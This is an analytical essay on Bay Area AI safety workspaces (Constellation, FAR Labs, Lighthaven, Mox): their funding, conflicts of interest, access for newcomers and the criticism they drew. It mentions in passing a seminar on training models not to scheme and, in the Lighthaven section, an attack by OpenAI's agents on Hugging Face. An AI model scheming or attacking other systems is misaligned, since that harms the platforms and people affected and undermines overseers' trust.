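Omega described itself as two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, plus others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. The main writer had no technical background. The group drew on conversations with current and former Redwood staff and with people who had spent time in and around Constellation, and it left out details that might have identified them. It didn't say how many people it spoke to or how it found them.

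Redwood saw a draft and sent corrections before publication. Nobody else outside the group seems to have checked the final version. Omega said the work took at least 50 hours and that, with more time, they would have sent it to other reviewers too. The main writer later admitted not scrutinising some contributions thoroughly enough. They didn't say which ones, but the paragraphs about the office are probably among them. According to the post's list of edits, Omega went back to the "primary contributor" of that material only after publishing it, and then corrected it. Much of what the group knew about the office may therefore have come through one person.

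### Pressure to conform

| Complaint | People who made it | Members among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to conform or defer | About 10 or more | 5 |
| Feeling seen as a possible partner more than as a colleague | 5 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The people who complained of pressure to conform said they couldn't be as free or loose at Constellation as they would have liked, for example in lunchtime conversations. When a reader asked for more detail, Omega explained that people felt they had to act as they thought the funders and senior leaders wanted.

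This is easy to believe, because Constellation then housed Open Philanthropy's staff and people from ARC, CEA, OpenAI and the Atlas Fellowship, which recruited talented young people. A junior researcher could be eating between a possible employer and a possible funder, so a friendly question about their work might feel like an interview.

The first version of the complaint described only social pressure to defer or to act in a certain way. A commenter called Larks objected that this was too broad to mean anything, because every organisation puts some pressure on people, such as to wipe down the exercise machines, and nearly every employer expects staff to follow instructions. Omega agreed that the claim was hard to judge and added the detail about lunch on 4 April. It made the edit in a hurry by pasting in part of its reply to Larks, including a promise to edit the post, which is still in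 the text.

Larks was right about the original wording. The comparison with an employer is less convincing, because most members didn't work for Redwood. Someone from MIRI, for example, had no duty to defer to others at lunch about which research was worth doing.

Omega thought the problem was worse at Constellation than at Lightcone or Open Philanthropy's own office, though it allowed that those might have it too. It gave no counts for any of the three. It had also been gathering material for a critique of Redwood, so it would have heard more about Redwood's office even if all three were equally bad. Habryka, who ran Lightcone, had blamed both Lightcone and Constellation for making "inner circle dynamics" worse. He spoke under his own name and was well placed to see something like the same problem, but his account doesn't support Omega's claim that Constellation was worse.

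The complaints from five members are hard to interpret without knowing how many members Omega asked. Five would be most of the people asked if Omega spoke to eight members, but only 5% if it spoke to 100. It is also unclear whether the five raised the subject themselves or had already discussed it with each other. Still, if they independently described the same pressure, this was more than one person's grudge. People who depended on the office or its funders also had good reason to keep quiet.

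Such deference might discourage newcomers from developing their own ideas. Omega reports that a speaker at a machine learning camp elsewhere in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 told participants that only one person in the field had a good research agenda, and that this person sent all his ideas to Redwood. The speaker said the best thing they could aim for was a job there. This is a second-hand report of one talk, and Constellation may have had nothing to do with it.

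### Feeling seen as a possible partner

The second row of the table rests on less evidence about the office. Only two or three of the people were members of Constellation, and Omega was describing how others treated them both inside and outside it. Omega acknowledged that work and private life overlap in the Bay Area's EA community and that this was not Redwood's fault. Technical AI safety was also even more male than software engineering. The people Omega spoke to faulted the offices' leaders for paying too little attention to the problem.

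Omega corrected this part twice on 31 March. The first correction clarified that the complaints were about Constellation, because the earlier wording had seemed to include Lightcone. The second separated what had happened at Constellation or related events from what its members had done elsewhere. Omega also removed a claim that people had felt uncomfortable about being flirted with, after learning that this had not happened at Constellation.

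These corrections make the post more accurate, but they also show how little Omega had checked about where the events happened. Two or three people could still be a large share of the affected group. If they were all women, and 15 of the office's 100 members were women, they would be 13 to 20% of the women there. Omega didn't report the number of members or how many were women.

One woman replied in the comments that she felt very comfortable at Constellation. She had never felt that she had to defer, or that people valued her more as a possible date than for her ideas. She worked at ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models and later became METR, which had used the office while getting started. She cautioned that her experience might not be typical, because she was socially very close to people at Redwood, was happy to hold her ground, and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered others.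 She also opposed pressure to balance the numbers of men and women, because she had worked in places that did this by hiring women for non-technical jobs, and people there then assumed that she wasn't technical either.

Another commenter, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, said he liked Constellation a lot. He suggested an anonymous feedback form, since few people would send a complaint to a named member of staff. Someone who helped run the office answered that members already had such a form, though it wasn't well suited to outsiders. Omega was recommending formal and informal ways to complain, and Constellation already had one. Omega's sources may not have known about the form or may not have trusted it.

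### Redwood as the operator

Members also had reason to care how Redwood treated its employees, since they shared a building with them and Redwood decided who could use it. Omega had heard that Redwood had dismissed several people after personal setbacks made them temporarily less productive, and that trial periods lasted up to four months. At least four people had left, considered leaving or turned down work there because of the culture and the lack of diversity, especially the lack of women. Omega thought Redwood's leaders did not make culture or diversity a priority. Redwood told Omega privately that it disagreed.

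In the comments, a former employee said they had an awful time at Redwood for much the same reasons. Another person had learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their contract early. After talking to Buck Shlegeris, they attributed it to poor communication.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied at length. He conceded that Redwood had grown too fast, that this had strained inexperienced managers, and that some people had had an unexpectedly bad time as a result. He defended parts of the research and thought Redwood was in a much better position than six months earlier. He did not discuss the atmosphere at Constellation or the conflicts of interest with the funder, which surprised one reader because Thomas had seen the critique in advance.

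### The funder in the building

The complaint about Open Philanthropy is the more important one for judging what the office did to the spread of knowledge. It has several steps:

1. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of Redwood's money, including the money for Constellation. It also paid Redwood for the space its own staff used.
2. Many of its staff worked in the office, and one of its two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. There were also close personal ties between senior people at Redwood and Open Philanthropy grantmakers.
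3. Open Philanthropy could therefore learn about Redwood's plans and unpublished results in person.
4. Research groups usually have to publish so that funders who don't know them can judge their work. Redwood had much less need to.
5. Outsiders were left with too little to judge Redwood by, while the one funder that could judge it might not be impartial.

If this is right, Constellation spread Redwood's results to the people in the building but gave Redwood less reason to write them up for everyone else. The control engineer from the earlier example would have been worse off unless she got a desk there. Omega also believed that Redwood hoped to influence AI companies partly by getting to know their researchers at Constellation, which would have made a public reputation less important to Redwood.

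Redwood published rather little. By Omega's count, conferences had accepted only two of its papers. Many other results appeared only on the Alignment Forum, a website that machine learning researchers outside the community seldom read, and Redwood had never written up a significant share of its work for outsiders.

The first two steps are mostly public record, apart from the personal ties. Thomas's reply supports the third. He recalled that two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him several times against expanding so quickly, which means they were following Redwood closely. Thomas went ahead anyway and only later decided they had been right, which means Redwood also felt free to ignore its main funder.

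The fourth step is weaker, because Redwood had other reasons not to publish. It did much of its research to decide what to do next, and some of its leaders worried that poor papers could do harm. Omega thought that writing up a project took only 10 to 20% of the time spent on it, but Nanda thought that aiming seriously for an academic publication took more. People who reviewed the critique for Omega had seen some of the unpublished work, and the group concluded that it was generally weaker than what Redwood had published. Much of it might have gone unpublished even if the funder's staff had worked elsewhere. Before Constellation existed, MIRI had also decided to keep its research private by default.

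There is better evidence that being close to colleagues discourages publishing. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a later article in the AI publication Transformer, recounts three reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given David Krueger, an AI professor, for avoiding academic venues. They were too busy, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The last reason applies particularly well to a place like Constellation, but an office of independent researchers with no funder in the building and no shared donor could discourage publishing in the same way.

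### Was the funder biased?

Omega suspected that the relationship had led Open Philanthropy to give a young organisation too much money too soon. One commenter replied that funders often take a seat on the board and that this is usually considered responsible. After FTX collapsed, people criticised its investors for not having a board seat.

This is a fair defence of the board seat but not of the whole arrangement. An investor who misjudges a company because he likes its founders will eventually find out from its sales. A donor to a research group that publishes little has no comparable check, and personal ties make it even harder to be objective. Another commenter asked who the people were, whether their relationships had begun before the grants, and whether the grantmakers involved could have influenced the grants. The critique doesn't include the answers, and without the last two it establishes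 only a risk of bias.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, disagreed with much of Omega's criticism of its research. He thought Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years. His defence of Shlegeris persuaded some of Omega's members to think better of Shlegeris as a researcher. But he partly agreed with Omega about Open Philanthropy, the funder. He was disappointed that it had not funded some academics he considered obvious choices, and saw this as a bias against academia. He also guessed that the board seat had led it to spend far more time on Redwood than on most grantees.

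An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then explained what had happened to a list of academics that Steinhardt had sent in November and December 2022. She said she had been working full time on applications from people who had lost money in the FTX collapse, and had been slower to contact the academics than she should have been. She hadn't rejected anyone on the list over a disagreement with him, and she planned to speak to several of them that spring.

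Her account suggests how an office could affect grants without anyone acting improperly. Nanda pointed out that Open Philanthropy lacked grantmakers' time and knowledge about applicants more than it lacked money. A busy grantmaker can assess somebody she meets every week much faster than a professor whose papers she would have to read first. People in the building would therefore have an advantage even if nobody there had a friend or partner at Open Philanthropy, and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would do little to reduce it.

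### Anonymous critics

Some readers objected to Omega's methods. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, posted from a throwaway account, accuses the group of mixing facts with opinions and gossip. It argues that people should be able to face their accusers, and proposes that a small panel of trusted people check anonymous critics' credentials, funding and biases. One reader replied that if people needed a throwaway account even to criticise Omega, they must be more afraid of speaking openly than the reader had thought.

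The panel is a good idea, but knowing who was behind Omega would not show whether its claims were true. Omega's interview notes would have been more useful to the panel, because they could have shown how many people Omega had asked and how often one person's story had reached it twice. Omega said it stayed anonymous because signing would have been professionally unwise. One would expect it to say this if its account of the funder was correct, but someone with a private grudge would say the same, so the anonymity is not evidence either way.

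Habryka apparently wrote a later comment on *Omega's Shortform*. He disagreed quite strongly with the critique of Redwood, without saying which parts, but was glad that somebody was examining organisations in the field, especially after FTX.

### The missing follow-up and later changes

Omega promised a separate post about Constellation and said it would send a draft there first. The staff member who replied for Constellation said that the culture mattered a lot to the office's mission, but suggested leaving a fuller response until that post. The post seems never to have appeared. Omega's LessWrong page shows critiques of Redwood and of Conjecture, another alignment organisation, and a July 2023 introduction to the series. As a result, the public has neither the details Omega held back nor Constellation's full answer to them.

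Omega probably stopped the series just because it ran out of energy. Readers were much harsher about the Conjecture critique, which had taken many weekends to write, and the main writer commented afterwards about a difficult few days. Omega planned to write about Anthropic next, but found it hard to recruit people for unpaid, anonymous work that might bring them a lot of criticism. A reader later told Omega they were sorry the series had stopped.

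Constellation became independent of Redwood later in 2023, so a research group no longer runs the office where its main funder's staff work. It is unclear whether the critique influenced the split. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, is as important to Constellation as before, and many of Astra's mentors work there. Constellation now judges individual applicants partly on "fit", which could add to the pressure to conform if reviewers prefer people who think as they do.

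Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, makes a similar complaint about the field as a whole. It warns that people may mistake groupthink for truth when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings. Its sources generally thought that people handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith. It also points out that academics often marry each other. However, an academic's spouse seldom works for the foundation that provides most of the field's funding.

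## FAR Labs: the office that opened as Lightcone's closed

In March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed, their tenant FAR.AI opened its own shared office, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley. FAR.AI was a research nonprofit less than a year old, best known for finding ways to beat Go programs that play better than any human. At the end of 2023 it had about 12 full-time staff, led by chief executive Adam Gleave and chief operating officer Karl Berzins. Three of the staff ran FAR Labs, supported the researchers and organised FAR.AI's events.

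### Which tenants came along

Lightcone Infrastructure shared its offices with two other anchor organisations, AI Impacts and Encultured. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), AI Impacts was at FAR Labs by December 2023, along with several independent researchers and MATS, many of whose participants had worked at the Lightcone Offices. FAR.AI then counted four anchor organisations but named only three, including itself. Encultured may have been the fourth, or it may have gone elsewhere.

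FAR Labs had about 30 members in October 2023, while at least 100 people had had nearly permanent access to the Lightcone Offices. Even if all 30 had come from Lightcone, about 70 others had to find somewhere else to work. Some presumably went to Constellation, rented their old rooms from WeWork or worked at home, but nobody seems to have kept track.

### Did the closure withdraw support?

The grant record mostly supports the commenter who thought the displaced organisations had quickly raised money for a new office from the same funders. Open Philanthropy recommended $280,000 for FAR Labs, and Good Ventures says a later grant for the office followed support in March 2023. Pace had announced the closure on 26 January, so the funders probably agreed to the money within about nine weeks. FAR.AI had a small head start because Pace had interviewed its leaders about the closure before announcing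 it.

The commenter was also right about the funders. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the replacement, had also been one of Lightcone's main funders, as Lightcone wrote in the EA Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*

Open Philanthropy paid much less this time, though. The $280,000 was a fifth of the Lightcone Offices' annual running costs. At Lightcone's cost per member, it would have supported an office of 30 people for about eight months. Membership fees make up some of the difference, but Open Philanthropy is still covering the expense when an organisation pays for its desks out of an Open Philanthropy grant. After the March grant, Open Philanthropy also gave FAR.AI another $460,000 for general support.

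For organisations that funders already liked, the closure mainly meant a new landlord and a new expense. People without an employer probably lost more, because none of them could easily raise $280,000 and FAR Labs gave priority to organisations. This result is awkward for Lightcone because Pace had been unhappy that so many people got desks through their good standing, and good standing with Open Philanthropy was what displaced tenants most needed to get a new office.

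The closure still left fewer desks, most of them no longer free, and let Lightcone's staff spend their time on something else. A new operator might also have chosen its members more carefully, which would have met some of Lightcone's concerns. But the community loses an office permanently only if funders share the operator's doubts, and Open Philanthropy evidently didn't, since it gave Constellation $3 million a few months later.

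### Dues and grants

After FAR Labs' first six months, Ben Goldhaber invited applications from the public in *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, a post dated 2 October 2023 on the EA Forum's *FAR AI* page. He wrote that members' dues covered the daily running costs, while grants would pay for programmes, workshops and outside visitors. The office was breaking even or making a slight loss, and FAR.AI wanted its members eventually to support it in full.

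Goldhaber didn't state the fees. FAR.AI's current *Programs* page doesn't list them either, though FAR.AI writes there that it prices longer memberships to cover operating costs. For comparison, the Lightcone Offices cost about $1,160 a month per member, or about $930 without the extra rent Lightcone thought it was paying for flexibility. FAR Labs provides similar things, including desks, meeting rooms and catered lunches and dinners, so it might need to charge each member around $1,000 a month to cover its costs from dues alone. A funded organisation could afford this fairly easily, but it would be a lot for someone living on savings while trying to enter the field.

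Grants have remained important. The table shows some of the money that Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, has given FAR.AI.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $280,000 | FAR Labs |
| After March 2023 | $460,000 | General support |
| 2024 | $1.7 million over three years | FAR Labs |
| April 2024 | $1.8 million over two years | Events and outreach |
| September 2025 | $28.7 million over three years | Research, fellowships and governance |

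The second grant for FAR Labs, listed under "FAR Labs Office Space" in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024), comes to about $47,000 a month. Divided among 40 members, that is $1,180 each, slightly more than the Lightcone Offices' total cost per member. Unless most of the money goes to visitors and programmes, FAR Labs is still a long way from covering its costs with members' dues. Salaries probably use a good part of the grant. FAR.AI offered $90,000 to $125,000 a year for someone to run the space, or 16 to 22% of the yearly grant, and it also has a community manager.

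Open Philanthropy classed the first grant as work on the risks of advanced AI, but classed the second, like its 2024 grants to Constellation, as support for growing the community. Within about a year of the Lightcone closure, it was therefore funding the replacement office explicitly for that purpose.

FAR.AI as a whole also depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it presents its funding as diverse, listing Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others alongside Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving committed $28.7 million of the total, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026). That is 82 to 96% if "over $30 million" means between $30 million and $35 million. FAR.AI would find it almost as hard as Constellation to replace its main funder.

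### Who can join

In 2023, members had to be actively working on AI safety or a related area. Goldhaber defined this fairly broadly, including governance, advocacy, fundraising and building up the field. He hoped to add one to three alignment organisations and perhaps a handful of independent members, for a total of 40 to 50 people. He also wanted the office to welcome many viewpoints.

This rule looks more open than Lightcone's because it depends on what someone does, not on their reputation. However, FAR.AI had only 10 to 20 places to fill and didn't explain how it would choose among people who met the rule, so reputation could easily have influenced its choices. The preference for organisations also means that employers choose many of the people in the building, as they do at Constellation.

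Charging for desks should let the staff turn away fewer people than Lightcone had to, but it doesn't help newcomers who can't pay.

The control engineer from the earlier example would probably do best to apply as a visitor. FAR Labs now hosts visitors free for up to four weeks, and FAR.AI invites applications from independent researchers and people working on a particular project. Four weeks would be enough for her to learn that someone had already tried her idea, and perhaps to find a better one. The stay is shorter than Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, but she could apply for that only if she already worked full time in the field. FAR.AI asks applicants to be "committed to advancing trustworthy & secure AI", which she could show with a good research plan. She would have to pay for her own travel and housing unless FAR.AI or somebody else helped.

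FAR.AI also gives out grants, using $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Because it has little time to evaluate applications, it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. People at FAR Labs have more chances to meet such experts than people working alone, but there is no sign so far that working there helps them get grants. The four grants that FAR.AI lists went to university researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich.

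### Forty members

| Date | Members of FAR Labs | Staff of FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | About 30 | – |
| December 2023 | About 40 | 12 |
| September 2025 | Over 40 | Over 30 |
| 2026 | 40 | Over 45 |

FAR Labs reached the bottom of its target range within two months of the open call and has hardly grown since. The later figures come from two job advertisements, *Co-working Space Manager* and *Technical Project Manager, Red Team*. FAR.AI may have reused an old number, as Constellation seems to have done in some of its own advertisements, or the office may be full. Constellation's weekly attendance more than doubled over part of the same period.

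FAR.AI's own growth makes the membership figure harder to interpret. In December 2023 its staff could have filled at most 12 of the 40 places. By 2026 it had more employees than FAR Labs had members, so either many employees work elsewhere or FAR.AI doesn't count them as members. If it does count those who work in Berkeley, they could have taken over much of the office without changing the total, which would make FAR Labs more like a company office with some outside members.

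The other current tenants are harder to establish. FAR.AI's *Programs* page lists the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds tools for forecasting and estimation, as a member organisation. MATS has used Lighthaven for its programme more recently.

Fellows may soon need places too. In January 2026 FAR.AI announced plans to double its research team from 15 to more than 30 and to support more than 20 fellows a year with mentors and research projects. It didn't say where the fellows would work. If they all came to FAR Labs at once, they would need half as many desks as it has members, but some might be newcomers who couldn't otherwise afford to be there.

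### Seminars and discussion evenings

FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that FAR Labs was meant to help young organisations and research projects by "enabling knowledge sharing and mutual support between members". It held short talks, lunchtime sessions, workshops, happy hours and a weekly seminar. Early speakers came from FAR.AI, AI Impacts, Rethink Priorities and Oxford University. Later speakers have included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and *FAR Seminar* lists an autumn 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn on whether developers can train models not to scheme.

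FAR.AI also streams the seminar, so the engineer could watch from her own university. But she would miss the lunch conversation, where a speaker might admit which experiments had failed.

Some events are for people outside the field. FAR Labs and Ai Salon, a discussion group founded in San Francisco, have tried a series of evenings with dinner and then a moderated conversation of about 90 minutes. Twenty people came to an evening on why warnings about AI fail to persuade the public, and 19 came to one on Ai Salon's theme of emotional reliance on AI, which had a waiting list.

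Ai Salon chooses who can attend these evenings by the "levels of interest and passion" in their answers to registration questions. FAR Labs' event space holds 50, so the limit probably has more to do with keeping the conversation small than with a lack of space. Getting in is still much easier for an outsider than getting a desk or a fellowship, since it requires no referee, employer or research record. She is unlikely to hear many unpublished results there, but she might meet someone who could share some.

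Ai Salon announced an evening on funding to discuss whether longtermist and EA donors favour some research agendas over others, and which groups they overlook. FAR Labs deserves credit for agreeing to host this discussion, given how much of its money comes from the largest of those donors. Even so, a member waiting to hear about a grant might have spoken less freely.

### Little evidence and little criticism

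Nobody seems to have published a study of whether FAR Labs helps its members. FAR.AI wrote in January 2026 that the office had become "a hub for AI safety innovation", but gave no figures. The papers it often mentions are its own, and it doesn't say how many of them began in a conversation with another tenant. The person who runs the space is supposed to track usage and member satisfaction. These figures would help FAR.AI improve the office, but they wouldn't show whether members learn from each other.

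FAR Labs has also attracted far less public criticism than Constellation. Goldhaber's announcement received 63 points and no comments on the EA Forum. FAR Labs may actually have fewer problems. It is smaller, and FAR.AI hasn't listed its main funder as a tenant, so members may feel less need to impress people at lunch.

But a small office would produce few complaints even if it were no better than Constellation. Omega heard from five Constellation members who felt pressure to conform. If Constellation had 100 members at the time, the same rate at FAR Labs would be two people out of 40, and their colleagues could probably guess who they were.

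## Lighthaven and Mox: later spaces on other terms

FAR Labs kept the shared office and began charging for it. Lightcone gave up most of the office but kept the Rose Garden Inn, which it turned into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and training programmes. Two years later, Mox opened in San Francisco, with paying members and public events almost every day.

### Buying the Inn

Lightcone bought the Inn in November 2022 with a $20 million loan from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn. About $16.5 million was for the property and $3.5 million for renovation. A LessWrong reader found the lender's name in the county records and asked in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* why Lightcone hadn't used a more ordinary lender, but nobody replied.

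The buildings had more water and mould damage than Lightcone expected. It spent $7 million to $8 million on the work, including $1.2 million for a neighbouring property. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy provided most of what the loan didn't cover. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* gives a guide price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects Lightcone thinks are good for the world. At those rates, a five-day workshop for 30 people costs $15,000 to $37,500.

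Lightcone later compared Lighthaven's cost with that of keeping its old offices. Lighthaven had by then spent about $3 million in donations on renovation and lost $1.5 million in running costs, while the offices would have cost around $2 million over the same period. Lighthaven therefore cost $2.5 million more, if the property is worth the $20 million Lightcone owes on it. Lightcone thought that someone who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million, which would raise the difference to $7.5 million. It also doubted that anyone would have funded the project in advance without FTX's appetite for risk.

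### Was it consistent to open another building?

Lightcone closed a rented office in early 2023, partly because it worried the office might be strengthening a harmful community. By early 2025 it was asking donors to support Lighthaven, a much grander building, and a reader on LessWrong challenged it to explain the change. Habryka replied with three ways in which Lighthaven was a very different kind of space. A colleague, apparently Ben Pace, added that the team had come to regret the community it first invested in, but had never decided that physical spaces were unimportant.

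The first difference Habryka named was that Lighthaven charges for most things, which he thought made relations with its users much less "weird and sycophantic". This is plausible, because a client who pays for a weekend doesn't need Lightcone's good opinion the way someone with a free desk did. But Lightcone still offers lower prices to projects it approves of, so its good opinion can save some clients money.

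Charging also gives Lightcone a reason to accept clients it dislikes, since bookings help pay the interest on the loan. A critic complains in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* that Lighthaven will host people the critic believes are working on destroying the world, and asks whether it is a charity or a commercial venue. It is some of both, and Tagvenue's *Lighthaven* advertises one of the houses to the public, with a wedding licence available and Habryka listed as the event manager.

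The second difference is that Lighthaven has only 10 to 20 residents, including Lightcone's own staff, compared with about 100 at the old offices. The core team is about six people, so about 4 to 14 residents come from outside. Habryka felt good about supporting all the residents, but would have felt at least very conflicted about offering the same to everyone from the old offices. This answers Pace's complaint about having to support people whose work he didn't admire. There is still an inner circle of the kind Habryka had worried about, but such a small group is less of a problem if few people's careers depend on joining it.

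Third, Lightcone was more selective about residents at Lighthaven, but the space was less insular because its events brought in people from neighbouring communities. More than 600 people came to the 2025 LessOnline, Lightcone's annual festival for bloggers. They included well-known rationalists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and writers from outside the movement, such as the economist Scott Sumner.

Thornton (2026), in *Public hands*, gives a less flattering account of an evening at Lighthaven for people afraid that AI would kill them. She didn't share that fear, but a friend invited her when her other plans fell through. She heard a Redwood researcher talk about an attack he had helped investigate, by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. So an outsider could easily get in and hear from someone with first-hand knowledge. Later the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands, and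 a panellist took them to another room. Thornton thought he wanted them out of the way. He may have meant to give them a proper discussion, but either way they ended up talking mostly to each other.

None of the three points fully answers Habryka's earlier doubt about whether helping this community was good for the world. Lighthaven's largest client in 2025 was MATS, whose participants had filled many desks at the old offices. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, MATS booked the campus for five months and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue. Lightcone had stopped giving researchers free desks and was now renting rooms to the programme that trained them. That is easier to defend if Lightcone thinks MATS does good, because the rent would hardly make up for any harm the programme did.

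To estimate Lighthaven's benefit, Habryka guessed that about 1% of the 1,000 most important conversations in the Bay Area that year, or only about ten, took place during events there. Nobody could check which conversations these were.

### Who can afford it

For many organisations it already knew, Lightcone set the price with a simple formula. The organiser stated the most they would pay, and Lightcone estimated the extra cost of hosting the event. The price was halfway between the two:

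*price = (most the organiser would pay + extra cost to Lightcone) / 2*

If an event cost Lightcone $40,000 and was worth $80,000 to the organiser, the organiser paid $60,000 and each side gained $20,000. A poorer group that could spend only $50,000 paid $45,000 for the same event. The formula was generous because it let in any group that could cover the extra cost. But it depended on organisers giving an honest figure when a lower one would save them money, and Lightcone used it with groups it already had a relationship with, so a stranger couldn't count on the same terms.

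Organisers valued their events on average at about twice the extra cost, so they paid around three-quarters of what the events were worth to them. Lightcone used this to argue that Lighthaven was worth funding in 2025 as long as it cost less than $4.12 million. The argument works only for donors who already think the organisations holding the events are worth funding, which Habryka had come to doubt in 2023.

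For individuals, the clearest evidence comes from Inkhaven, a residency in November 2025 where 41 writers each published a post every day. They paid $2,000 to $4,000, and around half needed financial help. Without that help, the fee would probably have kept many of them out. Lightcone lost about $50,000 on the month, mainly because it couldn't rent the campus to someone else.

Charging for space seems to widen access for groups with a budget and narrow it for people without one, unless somebody pays for them. It also gives organisers much of the say over who attends. MATS picks its own participants, so a newcomer whom nobody at Lightcone has heard of can spend weeks on the campus if MATS accepts her.

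### Lighthaven's finances

| Lighthaven in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 million |
| Running costs | $2.6 million |
| Interest for 2025 | $1.0 million |
| Shortfall for the year | $0.4 million |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| Total covered by donations | $1.4 million |

Lightcone spent another $1.7 million in donations on its other projects, including LessWrong. The building therefore accounted for 45% of the donated money spent that year, or 19% excluding the late interest.

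Lighthaven came fairly close to paying for itself, but closing the remaining gap may be difficult. Under one projection from June 2026, revenue would reach $3.5 million that year and produce enough profit to cover the interest. This seems to leave out property tax of about $300,000, from which Lightcone has applied for an exemption. With the tax included, the venue earned $600,000 before interest in 2025. Even if another $300,000 of revenue cost nothing to earn, the venue would still be $100,000 short of covering the interest. MATS was also moving to a space of its own. Lightcone expected to earn more per day from other clients eventually, but in June, bookings for autumn 2026 looked sparse.

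Lightcone has few large funders available to it. Coefficient Giving no longer supports it, and Habryka believes Lightcone is on some kind of blacklist. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving explained that Good Ventures had decided to leave this broad area before its staff reached a decision on Lightcone. Unlike Constellation and FAR Labs, Lighthaven can't rely on the field's main funder to cover its losses, though some clients presumably pay with that funder's money.

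In December 2025 Habryka warned that he would probably start selling Lighthaven if Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 donors had given $1,457,155 towards a $2 million goal, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. Some donors may have given by other routes, so the total was probably higher. Lighthaven was still holding events in September.

### The FTX claim

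FTX's bankruptcy estate sued in May 2024 to recover money FTX had given in 2022. The defendants included CFAR, Lightcone and the company Lightcone had set up for the Inn, as listed in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The estate complained that nobody had answered its repeated messages. Lightcone replied that it had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million in FTX grants before the collapse. It had offered the estate at least $700,000, which the estate had rejected without a counter-offer.

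The two sides had settled by December 2025. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a company through which he gives money, contributed $1.7 million to the settlement. Lightcone didn't publish the full amount, but their contribution alone is more than 40% of what Lightcone had received from FTX.

Most of this help was an advance on future grants. Tallinn will keep back half of whatever SFF's process recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million. He is both Lighthaven's lender and one of its main donors, and he has been patient so far, letting Lightcone pay a year's interest late. Lighthaven is independent of Coefficient Giving, but it now depends heavily on Tallinn.

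### Mox

Austin Chen of Manifund opened Mox after asking why every AI safety hub was in Berkeley. It began on 15 February 2025, according to Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF*, with $300,000 from Manifund and two floors on Mission Street. The previous tenant, Solaris, left behind furniture and fittings worth $100,000 to $200,000. Chen had listed Solaris and the Lightcone Offices among the shared spaces that had failed or were failing.

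Coworking spaces also seemed to Austin like poor businesses whose benefits mostly went to the tenants. He noted that Paul Graham had refused to offer one to the start-ups in his programme, Y Combinator. Austin also suspected that most of San Francisco's interesting AI work happened inside the companies, whose staff already had offices.

Within six weeks, Mox had more than 40 members and had held 20 events. People applied through an online form and paid a subsidised fee. Austin wanted to attract people who were "insanely great", but Mox's later criteria are more specific. Members should expect AI to transform the world soon, have a strong view of what a good outcome would be, and have a project that could plausibly help bring it about. The project does not have to be about AI safety, so animal welfare groups and ordinary technology start-ups work there too.

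Mox had asked donors for at least $1.6 million in its first year but raised $550,000. It kept its staff small and found cheap rent, and still grew to four floors. In spring 2026, Mox reported 183 members, 15 private offices and 50 to 80 people on a typical working day. It was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000 from memberships, offices and visiting fellowships. Its monthly spending came to $710 per member, of which donors covered $164, whereas the Lightcone Offices had cost donors about $1,160 per member. Part of the difference comes from attendance, since fewer than half of Mox's members come in on a given day.

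Donors gave Mox the $450,000 it wanted by the middle of March 2026. It hoped to cover its costs by the end of the year, with revenue rising by $10,000 to $15,000 a month for three to six months and costs levelling off at $160,000. It would break even after four months of growth at the faster rate, or six at the slower rate.

Austin and Shu (2025), in *Introducing the Mox Guest Program*, offered staff of partner organisations, including MIRI, Redwood and FAR.AI, two free visits to Mox a month, and 144 people had joined by the following spring. This should bring more people over from Berkeley, but the free visits go to people who already have a job in the field, so the control engineer from the earlier example would have to pay for a membership.

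She could still go to the events. Mox held 377 in its first year, and most cost their hosts little or nothing. Anthropic research scholars presented a paper on misaligned AI at one of them before publishing it. In 2022 she would probably have needed a friend in a Berkeley office to hear about such work early.

### Who meets whom

| | Lightcone Offices | Lighthaven | Mox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Mostly Lightcone | Mostly event organisers | Mox, its tenants and partners |
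| Regular users | About 100 members | 10 to 20 residents | 183 members |
| Who pays | Donors | Clients and donors | Members, tenants and donors |
| Usual contact | Daily, for months | Days or weeks | Daily for some, an evening for others |

Lighthaven brings together far more strangers than the old offices did, but usually not for long. Someone who meets ten new people a day at a three-day festival will meet 30 of the 600 people there. She may learn who works on what and whom to write to afterwards, but she is less likely to hear which experiments failed, because people tend to admit that to someone they have had lunch with for a month. The longer residencies and training programmes are better for this, but their organisers accept far fewer people.

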